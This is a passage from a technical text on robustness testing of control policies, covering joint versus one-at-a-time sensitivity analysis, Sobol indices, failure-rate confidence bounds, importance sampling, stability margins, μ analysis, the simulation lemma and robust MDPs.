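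Suppose the actuator limit and the growth rate vary independently and uniformly by up to 15% either way. About 3.4% of the combinations then fail, all in one corner of the range. Sweeping each parameter separately would find none of these failures, however small the steps. Testing 100 random combinations would give a 97% chance of finding at least one.

### The case against one-at-a-time analysis

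Saltelli and Annoni gave a geometric proof that one-at-a-time analysis is inefficient in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010). If each parameter is scaled to run from 0 to 1, the possible combinations form a cube with the nominal values at its centre. Moving one parameter at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, and all the points lie within a ball that just touches the faces. With three parameters, the ball fills about half of the cube. With ten, it fills only 0.25%, and the rest of the cube goes unexplored.

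No practical number of runs can fill a ten-dimensional cube, so the percentage filled proves little by itself. Distance from the centre is more informative. A one-at-a-time sweep goes no further than 0.5 from the centre, whereas a random combination of ten parameters is typically about 0.9 away. An ordinary machine with ten slightly wrong parameters can therefore be further from the nominal model than the most extreme point of the sweep.

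One-at-a-time analysis is adequate for a linear model, in which each parameter has the same effect everywhere and separate effects add up. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017), Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields. They could confirm that the model was linear in fewer than one paper in ten, but about a third of the papers varied one factor at a time. Engineering did better than most fields, with 38 papers that varied factors together and 16 that did not. Saltelli had previously put the share of deficient analyses at 96% for 2014, according to UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016). That estimate came from a keyword search, which probably missed papers that used simple joint methods without naming them.

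Modellers may prefer to vary one parameter at a time because any change in the result must then come from that parameter, and because moving many at once makes a simulation more likely to crash. Saltelli and colleagues count the crashes as an advantage because they expose bugs. Single sweeps are still the easiest way to explain a failure, but claiming that a policy is robust over a range of several parameters requires runs that vary them together.

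### Designs and their costs

The table compares the usual designs for ten parameters. Each run here is one evaluation of the performance metric.

| Design | Runs | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, five levels each | 41 | The effect of each parameter with the others at nominal |
| Every combination of two extremes | 1,024 | Which combinations of extremes fail |
| Every combination of five levels | 9,765,625 | The result at every point of the grid |
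| Random or Latin hypercube sampling | Any number | The spread of results and the share that fail |
| Morris screening, 20 repetitions | 220 | Which parameters matter little |
| Sobol indices, base sample of 1,000 | 12,000 | How much each parameter contributes, alone and jointly |

At one second per run, the five-level grid would take 113 days. The two-level design is feasible and includes every corner, but it would miss a failure in the middle of a range, such as the near mid-air collision that occurred only when the pilot responded slowly. Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues (2024) write in *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* that such factorial designs became widely used in the 1950s, and that researchers moved to random sampling in the 1980s, when computers became fast enough.

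In random sampling, the tester draws a fresh value for every parameter in every run. Latin hypercube sampling spreads each parameter's values more evenly across its range. For 100 runs, the tester divides each range into 100 equal parts, draws one value from each part, and shuffles each parameter's values before combining them into runs. This doesn't guarantee even coverage of the combinations, and 100 points in ten dimensions still leave large gaps. The runs are also no longer independent, so a tester who wants the simple statistical guarantees described below should use plain random sampling.

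Morris screening, which Max Morris published in 1991, also changes one parameter at a time, but from many different starting points. The tester starts from a random combination and changes one parameter by a fixed step Δ. The next parameter changes from there, without resetting the first, and so on through the list. Eleven runs give one "elementary effect" for each of the ten parameters:

EEᵢ = [ f(θ with θᵢ raised by Δ) − f(θ) ] / Δ

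Twenty repetitions take 220 runs and give 20 effects per parameter. The average of their absolute values indicates how much the parameter matters. The plain average can be near zero even for an important parameter, because positive and negative effects cancel. If the effects vary widely between starting points, the parameter has a nonlinear effect or interacts with others. If screening leaves four parameters that matter, a five-level grid over them takes only 625 runs.

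If the metric is a collision probability, each run in the table may need thousands of rollouts. A continuous metric, such as the smallest distance between two aircraft, gives more information per rollout and is usually better for screening.

### First-order and total Sobol indices

Sobol indices divide the variance of the result among the parameters. Let Y be the metric and X₁ to X₁₀ the uncertain parameters, which the tester draws independently. The first-order index of Xᵢ is

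Sᵢ = Var( E[Y | Xᵢ] ) / Var(Y)

The inner expectation is the average result with Xᵢ fixed and everything else varying. The index measures how much this average moves as Xᵢ changes, as a share of the total variance. The total index is

S_Tᵢ = E[ Var(Y | all parameters except Xᵢ) ] / Var(Y)

The total-effect index of Xᵢ is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the tester knew every parameter except Xᵢ. It includes the effect of Xᵢ alone and all its interactions with the other parameters.

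If Y = X₁·X₂ and each factor is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, Y has mean 0 and variance 1. Fixing X₁ at either value leaves the average of Y at 0, so the first-order index of X₁ is 0, and by symmetry so is that of X₂. When X₂ is known, however, Y is still +1 or −1 depending on X₁, so its variance is still 1. The total index of X₁ is therefore 1, and so is that of X₂. A tester who discarded parameters with low first-order indices would discard both, although together they completely determine Y. Varying one factor at a time from the midpoint, where both are 0, would also show no effect, because Y stays at 0 as long as either factor does.

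To estimate the indices for ten parameters, the tester draws two independent sets of 1,000 combinations, A and B, then makes a copy of A for each parameter, replacing that parameter's column with the one from B. A, B and the ten copies make 12 sets, which require 12,000 runs. Each copy differs from A in only one parameter, so comparing their results gives that parameter's total index. The copy shares only that parameter's values with B, so the tester gets its first-order index from how closely their results agree.

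In the unstable system starting at 0.4, both parameters vary by up to 15%. If Y is 1 for failure and 0 for recovery, the first-order indices are about 0.17 for the actuator and 0.13 for the growth rate, and the interaction accounts for the other 0.71.

The result depends on the metric, though. Suppose the tester records the margin at the starting state, which is the actuator's limit minus the outward push. The margin is nominally 0.2. The weaker actuator reduces it by 0.15 and the faster growth by 0.12, and these reductions add exactly, with no interaction. Two single sweeps would then have predicted the joint failure, because the total reduction, 0.27, exceeds the nominal margin. If the effects on the margin are nearly additive, recording how close each run came to failure can reveal a dangerous combination before anyone simulates it.

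Variance also reveals little about rare failures. If only one draw in 10,000 produces a combination that fails, a base sample of 1,000 will probably contain no failures, and the indices for a pass-or-fail metric will be meaningless.

### Separate and combined perturbations in NavRL++

Xu, Jin and Shimada (2026), in *NavRL++*, tested a neural network that steers drones and four-legged robots around obstacles by choosing their velocity. They trained it in a clean simulation, then added five kinds of error:

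- random noise in the estimated positions and velocities
- missed detections, in which the robot fails to see some of the moving obstacles
- delays of up to 0.1 seconds in the inputs
- delays of up to 0.04 seconds in the actions
- a velocity controller whose gain is up to 40% too high or too low

Missed detections alone lowered the success rate by more than 5% at every density of moving obstacles, while each of the other errors alone lowered it by about 1–3%. All five together lowered it by more than 10%, and by more than 15% in the densest scenes. The robot's commands also became much less smooth, with about 2.5 times the control effort of the clean simulation.

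A tester who looked only at the separate results would have underestimated the combined loss. Xu and colleagues describe the combined effect as compounded, but their rounded figures don't establish an interaction. Adding one loss of just over 5% to four losses of 1–3% gives roughly 9–17%, a range that includes the combined result. They could have separated addition from interaction by testing all 32 on/off combinations of the five errors.

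They later trained the network further with these errors included, and varied its speed limit and control frequency one at a time. At 2 m/s, lowering the frequency from 50 to 2 decisions a second cut the success rate among moving obstacles from 88% to 73%. At 50 decisions a second, raising the speed limit to 3 m/s made little difference. At 3 m/s and two decisions a second, the robot would travel 1.5 m between decisions, 50% further than in any combination they tested, so the separate sweeps give little idea of how it would perform.

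### How precise a failure rate is

For the three collisions in 10,000 rollouts reported in *Policy Validation*, the standard error divided by the estimate, called the relative standard error, is 0.58. For rare failures it is approximately

1 / √(number of failures)

so three failures give 1/√3, however many successful runs surround them. To bring the relative error down to 10%, the tester needs about 100 failures. At 3 in 10,000, that takes about 333,000 runs.

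The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −0.4 to 6.4 in 10,000, but a collision probability can't be negative. The formula assumes that errors in the estimate follow a symmetrical bell curve, which is a bad approximation with so few failures.

An exact interval uses the binomial distribution directly. For three collisions in 10,000 runs, it extends from about 0.6 to 8.8 in 10,000. If the true collision probability were at the lower end, three or more collisions would occur in only 2.5% of such tests, and if it were at the upper end, three or fewer would occur in only 2.5%. If the upper end had to lie below a worst acceptable level of 7 in 10,000, the policy would pass with the normal interval but fail with the exact one.

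### Sampling dangerous encounters more often

Importance sampling produces more failures from the same number of runs. The tester draws trajectories from a different distribution P′, chosen to make failures common, and corrects for this by weighting each result:

f(π) ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ f_traj(τᵢ) P(τᵢ) / P′(τᵢ)

If P′ makes a trajectory four times as likely as it really is, that trajectory counts for a quarter.

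The textbook applies importance sampling to a harder version of the aircraft problem, in which the encounter begins 20 seconds before the aircraft meet instead of 40. An exact calculation on a coarse grid first showed which starting altitudes and vertical speeds were most likely to end in a collision, and P′ gave those starts more probability. Importance sampling produced 939 collisions, compared with 246 from ordinary sampling with the same number of runs. Its estimate was close to the true value within 10,000 runs, and both methods had settled on the same value by 50,000.

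A badly chosen P′ can make the controller look safer than it is. Suppose P′ makes failures from weak motors common but failures from cold batteries 100 times rarer than in reality. Each cold-battery failure would count 100 times, but the sample may well contain none, and the estimate would then be too low with a deceptively small standard error. If P′ gives some failures no chance of occurring, more runs will never correct the estimate. The ideal P′ would produce only failures, each in proportion to its true probability, but constructing it requires knowing the failure probability that the tester wants to estimate.

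In a perturbation test, the weights must use the probabilities from the perturbed model. Running only the nominal model and reweighting its trajectories for each perturbation saves time, and it can work for a small change in the strength of normally distributed gusts. It can't work for the change in the aircraft's acceleration limit from 1 to 0.25 m/s², because the two models may share no outcomes after a single step, which makes the weights zero.

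### Comparing two conditions

Perturbation tests usually ask how much a failure rate changes. Statisticians call the reuse of random seeds, as in the robot-arm sweeps, the method of common random numbers. For estimates A and B from the two conditions,

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Shared gusts and starting states tend to make the same encounters hard in both conditions, so the covariance between the two sets of results is positive and their difference has less random error.

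Suppose 10,000 encounters produce 100 collisions in the nominal model and 120 in the perturbed one. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 15 collisions, so the increase of 20 could easily be chance. Now suppose both models are run on the same encounters, and 90 encounters end in a collision in both models, 10 only in the nominal model and 30 only in the perturbed one. The standard error falls to about 6, and the increase is more than three standard errors. Independent runs would need a sample more than five times as large for the same precision.

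Two runs with the same seed can still get different gusts. If the perturbed run issues an extra advisory, the simulator may draw an extra random number for the pilot's delay, which changes every later gust. Giving gusts, pilots and sensors separate random-number streams prevents this.

Xu and colleagues compared their robots' path lengths on the same 10,000 pairs of starting points and goals, but left out the failures. If one policy fails on the longest and most awkward routes, its average path will look shorter than if it had completed them. A fairer comparison would use only the routes that every policy completed and report the failures separately.

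### What a run of successes proves

A test often produces no failures. The estimated failure rate and its usual standard error are then both zero, but the true rate could be above zero.

If the true failure probability is ε, the chance that N independent runs all succeed is (1 − ε)^N. If it is higher than ε, the chance is smaller still. To conclude that the failure probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, the tester therefore needs

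(1 − ε)^N ≤ δ,  or  N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), showing that at most 1% of runs fail takes 299 successes in a row, and showing that at most 0.1% fail takes 2,995. As a rule of thumb, the number of runs N is about 3/ε, where ε is the highest acceptable failure rate, so a limit of one in a million would take about three million runs.

The 95% confidence level describes the test, not the probability that the policy is safe. A tester who wants to allow one failure needs 473 runs instead of 299 and must decide this before testing starts.

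Small field tests provide much weaker evidence. In most conditions of the vessel trials, the vessel reached all 15 goals. If the 15 trials in a condition are independent, 15 successes rule out only failure rates above 18% at 95% confidence.

The same rule applies to a sampled worst case, as Tempo, Bai and Dabbene showed in the 1990s. The tester draws N sets of parameters at random, measures the policy's performance with each, and notes the worst result. The chance that 299 independent draws all miss the worst 1% of possible parameter sets is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. So after 299 draws, the tester can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of parameter sets would give a worse result than the worst one in the sample. The same number of draws is enough whether the tester varies two parameters or 200.

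The rule doesn't limit how bad the remaining 1% could be. Suppose a policy fails only if three independent parameters are all in the worst tenth of their ranges. This happens in one draw in 1,000, so there is a 74% chance that none of 299 draws will include a failure. A directed search for failures is better suited to finding such a combination.

The tester can either draw new parameters for every rollout or run each set of parameters many times. The first method gives the average failure rate over the fleet. A rate of 0.5% could mean that every machine fails once in 200 runs, or that one machine in 200 always fails. To tell these apart, the tester needs the second method, which takes about three million rollouts if each of 299 sets is run 10,000 times.

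These guarantees hold only for the distribution that the tester sampled. In the unstable system, if the actuator limit and growth rate each vary by up to 10%, the worst combination is an outward push of 0.88 against an actuator limit of 0.90. The policy therefore always recovers from a state of 0.4. A million random runs would produce no failures, and the bound on the failure rate would be about three in a million. But if the parameters actually vary by up to 15%, the policy fails in 3.4% of cases.

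### Statistical verification of neural policies

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, used such a bound during training. They trained neural networks to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a four-rotor drone to a target. For each machine, they began with a small region of starting states that a conventional linear controller could provably handle, assuming a linear model. They trained the network on a limited set of scenarios from this region, then tested it on new random ones. They added any scenario that caused a failure to the training set and resumed training. Once a network passed, they enlarged the region in one direction, then trained and tested again.

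With ε and δ both set to 1%, a network that passes has, with 99% confidence, at most a 1% chance of breaking a safety limit or falling short of its stated performance. Passing requires at least 459 successes in a row under the zero-failure rule. The table gives the percentage of simulated scenarios that broke a safety limit. The rival methods are soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning method, and three versions of it with added safety measures.

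| Training method | Cart and pole, original region | Cart and pole, enlarged region | Drone, original region | Drone, enlarged region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with verification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC | 13.66 | 20.20 | 8.58 | 18.69 |
| SAC with a reward for stability | 2.57 | 7.20 | 5.26 | 14.95 |
| SAC with penalties for violations | 2.55 | 7.06 | 47.62 | 54.05 |
| SAC added to the linear controller | 4.97 | 8.35 | 14.60 | 40.65 |

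The other methods' learning curves did not show this, because all four methods had levelled off at similar average scores. Their worst runs were far below those averages. In the enlarged region of the cart-and-pole task, the lowest score was 1.3 for plain SAC and 447.8 for the verified network. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, since it trained on failures found by this kind of test, while the others trained for good average performance over varied simulations.

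The zeros mean the tests found no violations, but the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci introduced the verification procedure in *SMC-ES* (2026) and applied it to a simulated humanoid. They write that the resulting policy guarantees the humanoid never falls, whatever its initial state, which is a stronger claim than their certificate supports. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) has since reused the procedure.

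Repeated testing weakens the guarantee too. If the training loop produces ten unsafe networks in a row and each has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is almost 10%. A tester who plans for up to ten attempts can divide δ by ten, which raises the number of successes needed from 459 to only 688.

The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the original one for the cart and pole and 224.04 times as large for the drone. The cart's state has four dimensions and the drone's has 12, so if these are ratios of volume, which the method tries to maximise, both regions grew by about 57% per dimension on average.

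The overall bound, like an average over starting states, can hide a region where the controller often fails. The drone's original region makes up only 0.45% of the enlarged one, so a network could fail everywhere in the original region and still meet the 1% limit. That is unlikely here because the original region contains the mildest starting states, but the possibility is a good reason to sample the most common operating conditions separately. Curcio and colleagues reported results for both regions.

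The random scenarios varied the starting state and, for a more robust version of the network, added noise to the sensor readings and commands. A bound from these scenarios doesn't cover a wrong mass or an unexpected delay. The networks from the first stage of training had passed the same verification over the original region, but the one trained without noise later failed to stabilise the cart and pole. Neither of the first-stage drone networks completed its course in a more detailed simulator. The final networks did, and on the real drone they also withstood a powerful fan that made the linear controller fail.

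Curcio and colleagues conclude that a policy needs a large verified region to move to real hardware, and that the region's size can indicate whether the policy is ready. The final networks had also trained longer and on harder scenarios, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the larger region from that of the training.

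## Finding and bounding the worst case

Random sampling can show that failures are rare, but not how bad the rarest ones are. For a metric where lower is better, the worst case over a range Θ is

f_worst = max f(π; θ), over all θ in Θ

A tester can bound the worst case from above and below. A proof that no θ in Θ gives a result above some level establishes an upper bound. The worst result found by searching Θ is a lower bound. The policy passes if the upper bound is at or below the worst acceptable level c, and it fails if the lower bound is above c. Otherwise, the bounds don't settle whether the policy passes.

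For the unstable system dx/dt = 2x + u with |u| ≤ 1, starting at x = 0.4, a one-line proof bounds the worst case. If the growth rate and the actuator limit can each be wrong by a fraction r, the worst combination is the fastest growth with the weakest actuator. The policy recovers if 0.8(1 + r) < 1 − r, so it tolerates any combination of errors below 11.1%. If only one is wrong, the policy tolerates an actuator less than 20% too weak or a growth rate less than 25% too high. Few machines allow such a simple argument, but most of the methods below either extend it to harder cases or search for the worst combination directly.

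### Gain, phase and delay margins

Control engineers usually measure the robustness of a linear feedback loop by its stability margins. Suppose they cut the loop open and send in a sine wave of frequency ω. The wave passes through the controller and the machine, which can change its size and shift it in time. If it comes back the same size as the input and in step with it, the closed loop can sustain that oscillation by itself and is on the edge of instability.

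Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020), in *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, write the loop's response as L(jω) and multiply it by a factor f, which is 1 for the nominal model. The loop reaches the edge of instability when

1 + f L(jω) = 0

at some frequency. The gain margins are the largest and smallest positive values of f between which the loop stays stable, for example if an actuator is stronger or weaker than the model assumes. For the phase margin, f changes only the timing of the wave, and the margin is the smallest extra lag that brings the loop to the edge. The delay margin is the smallest extra delay that does so.

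At the crossover frequency, the wave comes back at its original size. A delay of τ seconds adds a lag of ωτ radians there, so

delay margin = phase margin in radians / crossover frequency

A phase margin of 45° is 0.785 radians. At a crossover of 2 rad/s, the loop tolerates 0.785/2 = 0.39 seconds of extra delay, or 19 whole time steps for a controller that updates 50 times a second. At a crossover of 20 rad/s, the same margin allows only 0.039 seconds. If a loop has several crossover frequencies, its delay tolerance is the smallest of the values calculated at each one.

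With the policy u = −4x, the loop has a crossover at 3.46 rad/s and a phase margin of 60°. The formula therefore gives a delay margin of 0.30 seconds, which matches the limit in the actuator tests. The loop also stays stable if its gain falls by less than half or rises by any amount.

The margin a controller needs depends on how accurate the model is near the crossover. Seiler and colleagues compare measurements from many hard disk drives with the simple model used to design their controllers. The model is accurate at low frequencies, but above a certain frequency the drives differ from it in both gain and phase. A margin of 45° might be enough for a slow controller but too small for a faster one on the same drive.

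These margins describe small movements around one operating point, so they don't cover saturation or rate limits. A neural network has no single L(jω), but a tester can still multiply its commands by a factor, or delay them, and increase the factor or delay until the machine starts to oscillate. This gives an estimate of the margins under the tested conditions, but not the proof that is possible for a linear loop.

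### An optimal controller with almost no margin

Good performance on the planning model does not guarantee any margin. The classic demonstration uses linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, which is optimal for a linear model with normally distributed noise and a quadratic cost. An LQG controller estimates the state from noisy measurements with a Kalman filter, then calculates the command from that estimate with a feedback rule.

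If the controller can measure every state exactly, it needs no filter, and the optimal feedback rule has guaranteed margins. For a system with a single command, the phase margin is at least 60°, and the gain can fall by half. The rule u = −4x only just meets this guarantee. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978), whose abstract reads "There are none," showed that no margins are guaranteed once the controller has to rely on a filter.

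His counterexample has two states, one command u and one measurement y:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu + w
y = x₁ + v

Here w is a random disturbance of intensity σ, v is measurement noise of intensity 1, and m is the actuator's gain. The filter is designed for m = 1. The controller minimises the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², where q sets the weight of the states relative to the control effort. The optimal command is −k times the sum of the two estimated states, with k = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter corrects each estimate by d times the error in the predicted measurement, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

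For the loop to be stable, both of these expressions must be positive:

1 + (1 − m)dk  and  d + k − 4 + 2(m − 1)dk

The first expression becomes negative when m exceeds 1 + 1/(dk). If d and k are both 100, the loop becomes unstable when the actuator is just over 0.01% stronger than in the filter's model. The second expression becomes negative when the actuator is about 1% weaker. By increasing q and σ, Doyle could make both margins as small as he liked.

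An actuator 6.25% too strong destabilises the loop for every choice of q and σ, because d and k are always greater than 4 and so 1/(dk) is always less than 1/16. If the controller could measure both states, the loop would be stable whenever m is above 2/k, which is less than a half. The plant itself is therefore not especially delicate, and the margin disappears only when the loop includes the filter, which assumes a fixed value of m.

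Doyle points out that the margins shrink as the designer puts less weight on control effort or assumes a stronger disturbance, adjustments designers had often made in the hope of reducing sensitivity. The example disproves a general guarantee, but it doesn't show how often optimal controllers are fragile. It is unusual in that one disturbance pushes both states at once, and many LQG controllers have ample margins. Doyle advised testing the margins of each design.

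### Several changes at once

A loop with good margins for gain and delay separately can still fail when both change together. With u = −4x, the loop stays stable if the gain doubles alone or if a delay of 0.2 seconds is added alone. But doubling the gain raises the crossover frequency to 7.75 rad/s, where the loop tolerates only 0.17 seconds of delay, so the two changes together make it unstable.

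Seiler and colleagues describe a loop that tolerates either 3.6 times its nominal gain or an extra lag of 29° alone, but is destabilised by a gain increase of about 23% and a lag of about 23° together. They warn that the problem matters most for controllers tuned by computer. An optimiser with enough freedom can improve the gain and phase margins while making the loop less robust to simultaneous changes in gain and phase. Older controllers, designed by hand from graphs, were usually too simple to have this problem.

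A machine with several actuators has more ways to hide a bad combination. One of their examples is a simplified spinning satellite with two control inputs. If the gains of the two inputs are f₁ and f₂, both nominally 1, the motion follows the characteristic equation

s² + (f₁ + f₂)s + f₁f₂ + 100(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) = 0

The loop is stable if f₁ + f₂ and the sum of the last two terms are both positive. With f₂ at its nominal value, the term multiplied by 100 is zero, so the loop is stable for every positive f₁. The same is true of f₂ when f₁ is nominal. Testing one input at a time therefore gives an unlimited gain margin and a phase margin of 90°. But if f₁ is 0.9 and f₂ is 1.1, the last two terms add up to 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and the satellite is unstable.

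The structured singular value, written μ, tests such combinations together. The engineer represents each uncertain factor by a number δᵢ, which is zero in the nominal model, and collects these numbers on the diagonal of a matrix Δ. The rest of the loop forms a second matrix, M. The loop is on the edge of instability when

det( I − M(jω)Δ ) = 0

at some frequency. If the size of Δ is the largest |δᵢ| in it, then

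μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ that makes the determinant zero)

A large μ means that a small combined error can destabilize the loop. The engineer calculates μ across all frequencies and takes its peak. The loop stays stable for every combination of errors with all the |δᵢ| below 1/peak, but at least one combination of exactly that size makes it unstable. For the satellite, the peak is about 10, so stability is guaranteed only while both gains stay within about 10% of nominal. If the two outputs can also vary, that range shrinks to about 5%.

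The word "structured" means that each δᵢ in Δ acts only at its own place in the loop, so the test excludes errors such as the command to one motor affecting another.

Calculating μ exactly is hard, but efficient algorithms can bound it. The search gives a lower bound by finding a combination of δᵢ values that destabilises the loop, and the proof gives an upper bound by showing that no combination below a certain size can. Suppose the engineer scales each δᵢ so that its plausible range ends at 1. If the upper bound on the peak of μ is 0.8, the loop is stable over the whole range and 25% beyond it. If the lower bound is 1.2, some combination inside the range makes the loop unstable. If the bounds are 0.9 and 1.1, the calculation doesn't show whether the loop is stable over the whole range.

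The result depends on which errors the analysis includes. For a simulated aircraft's pitch controller, Seiler and colleagues first varied only the gain on the signal to the control surface, and the analysis guaranteed stability between 0.44 and 2.26 times nominal. When they also varied the vertical force and pitching moment in the aerodynamic model, the guaranteed range for each of the three narrowed to between 0.65 and 1.54 times nominal.

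In this version of the test, each δᵢ is a complex number, so it changes the phase as well as the gain. That suits an actuator with unknown dynamics, but it makes the test pessimistic for an error that changes only the gain. For the loop that tolerates 3.6 times its nominal gain, the test guarantees only 1.59 times. More general versions of μ can treat some of the errors as real numbers.

The result applies only to the linear model. Seiler and colleagues recommend adding the destabilising perturbation to a detailed nonlinear simulation, where the tester can see whether the machine diverges or settles into a small oscillation, and whether an actuator reaches a limit first.

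### What the simulation lemma guarantees

The simulation lemma gives a similar guarantee for Markov decision processes. It limits how far the value of a fixed policy can change when the transition probabilities are slightly wrong. Because the policy is fixed, P(s′ | s) can stand for T(s′ | s, π(s)), and R(s) for the reward in state s, which lies between 0 and 1. The policy's value V in the true model and its value V̂ in the planning model, which has transition probabilities P̂, satisfy

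V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′)
V̂(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s) V̂(s′)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first sum is the effect of one wrong step. Let ε be the largest total absolute error, Σ |P(s′ | s) − P̂(s′ | s)|, in any state. The errors in each state add up to zero, so subtracting a constant from V doesn't change the sum. V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Subtracting the midpoint leaves values of at most 1/(2(1 − γ)) in absolute value, so the first sum is at most ε/(2(1 − γ)).

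The second sum carries forward the error in later values. If D is the largest difference between V and V̂ in any state, this sum is at most D. So D ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)) + γD, and therefore

D ≤ γε / ( 2(1 − γ)² )

With γ = 0.99, values run from 0 to 100. Suppose the total absolute error is 0.01, meaning the planning model assigns a probability of 0.005 to the wrong next states. The bound is then 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0002 = 49.5, so a policy with a planned value of 80 is only guaranteed a true value of at least 30.5. This bound is valid, but so loose that few engineers would approve a controller based on it.

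Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced part of this looseness to the proof. It adds a fresh error at every step, and over a long run these errors add up to more than the whole probability. They instead tracked how much the two models' predictions overlap. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the overlap, so it shrinks gradually and never goes below zero. With identical rewards, this gives

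D ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/( 1 − γ(1 − ε/2) )

For the same numbers, the bound falls to 33.1. Lobel and Parr also found a case that reaches this bound exactly. In the planning model, a machine stays forever in a state with reward 1. In the true model, at each step it has a 0.005 chance of moving permanently to a state with reward 0. This lowers its value from 100 to 66.9, a difference of 33.1.

So no better formula can exist if the tester knows only ε, γ and the range of rewards. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further improvement has to come from how the simulator is trained rather than from a cleverer analysis of the gap.

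Even the better bound is too loose to be of much use for rare events. In an encounter of 40 steps, an ε of 0.01 leaves an overlap of at least 0.995⁴⁰, or 82%. The two models' collision probabilities could therefore differ by up to 18 percentage points, when the probability itself might be only 3 in 10,000. The lemma also doesn't account for how close two outcomes are. When the aircraft's acceleration limit changes from 1 to 0.25 m/s², the two models may have no outcome in common after one step, even though their vertical speeds differ by only 0.75 m/s. In that case ε is 2, its maximum, and the bound allows almost any result.

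### Worst-case policy evaluation

A tester can get a much more useful bound by calculating the worst case for the actual policy. For each state s, the tester defines a set 𝒫ₛ of plausible transition probabilities, then solves

V(s) = R(s) + γ min Σ P(s′) V(s′), over all P in 𝒫ₛ

The equation has the same form as the one for an optimal policy, but the policy is fixed and an imaginary opponent, usually called nature, chooses the transition probabilities that are worst for it. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), the tester can start from any guess and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, it takes at most 459 passes to reduce an error of 100 to below 1.

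A small change to Lobel and Parr's example shows the benefit. Suppose the machine can leave the state with reward 0, with a nominal probability of 0.5 at each step. Nature can shift a probability of 0.005 in each state, so it makes the machine fall with probability 0.005 and recover with probability 0.495. The worst-case value is 99.0, a loss of about 1. The simulation lemma still allows a loss of 33.1, because it doesn't account for the machine's quick recovery.

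*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) cites a medical use of the method, in which researchers compared the worst-case costs of two existing colorectal cancer screening guidelines. As in a controller test, the policies were fixed and only the model was uncertain.

The sets often come from data, with each 𝒫ₛ containing the distributions close to the measured one. If the sets contain the true model with 95% probability, the policy's true value is at least as high as the calculated worst case with at least 95% probability. The 95% has to apply to all the states at once, though. With 1,000 states and an independent 95% set for each, some of the sets will almost certainly exclude the true distribution. Raising the confidence for each state to 99.995% solves this but makes the sets larger and the worst case more pessimistic.

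The equation also assumes that nature chooses separately in each state, a property called rectangularity. Suppose a drone flies through two gaps on a day with a steady wind. A wind from the left gives it a 10% chance of crashing at the first gap and none at the second, and a wind from the right reverses these probabilities. Either way, the drone crashes on 10% of flights. But if nature can choose separately at each gap, the worst case is a wind from the left at the first and from the right at the second, and the calculated crash probability is 19%.

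The 19% is still a valid upper bound, because letting the wind differ between gaps also allows every steady wind. A policy that passes under this assumption would therefore pass under any steady wind. But a policy may fail only because of a wind that changes direction between the gaps, so with a limit of 15% the test would reject an acceptable drone. The overestimate can grow with the number of states that share a parameter. With ten such gaps, alternating in the same way, the true worst case is 41% and the calculated one is 65%.

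With a single shared parameter, the simplest approach is to evaluate the policy exactly at each of many values, as in a one-at-a-time sweep. With many shared parameters, finding the worst case is hard in general. Grand-Clément proves this with a puzzle about a round trip between towns, which are the states. Only the starting town gives a reward. The model determines which road is taken out of each town, and a constraint links these choices across towns. The worst model delays the return for as long as possible, and the longest delay is a tour that visits every town exactly once. Deciding whether such a tour exists is a well-known hard problem, so no known method can quickly calculate the worst case for every set of models with linked choices.

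The worst case is easier to find for some sets with shared parameters. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) studies models in which a small number r of uncertain factors determine the transitions in every state, and nature chooses each factor separately. Finding the worst case then means solving a decision process with only r states.

### Searching a complex simulator

Most detailed simulators can't provide the equations or probabilities that these proofs need. The tester can still run the simulator and search for failures, which researchers call falsification. Corso and colleagues distinguish falsification from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. A falsification search can stop at the first failure it finds, however unlikely.

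The tester first has to define failure precisely enough for a computer to check. The search also needs a score that shows how close a run came to failure. For a near mid-air collision, a standard choice takes, in feet, the larger of

horizontal distance − 500  and  vertical distance − 100

at each moment, and then the smallest of these values over the run. A negative score means a near mid-air collision.

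The scale of each distance affects which scenarios the search explores. Two aircraft 1,000 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically score 500, while two aircraft 450 feet apart horizontally and 190 feet apart vertically score 90, so the second pair appears far closer to failure. Dividing the horizontal term by 500 and the vertical term by 100 changes the scores to 1.0 and 0.9, and the two pairs then appear about equally dangerous. Corso and colleagues describe this problem and note that rescaling works only if the tester knows roughly the range of each quantity.

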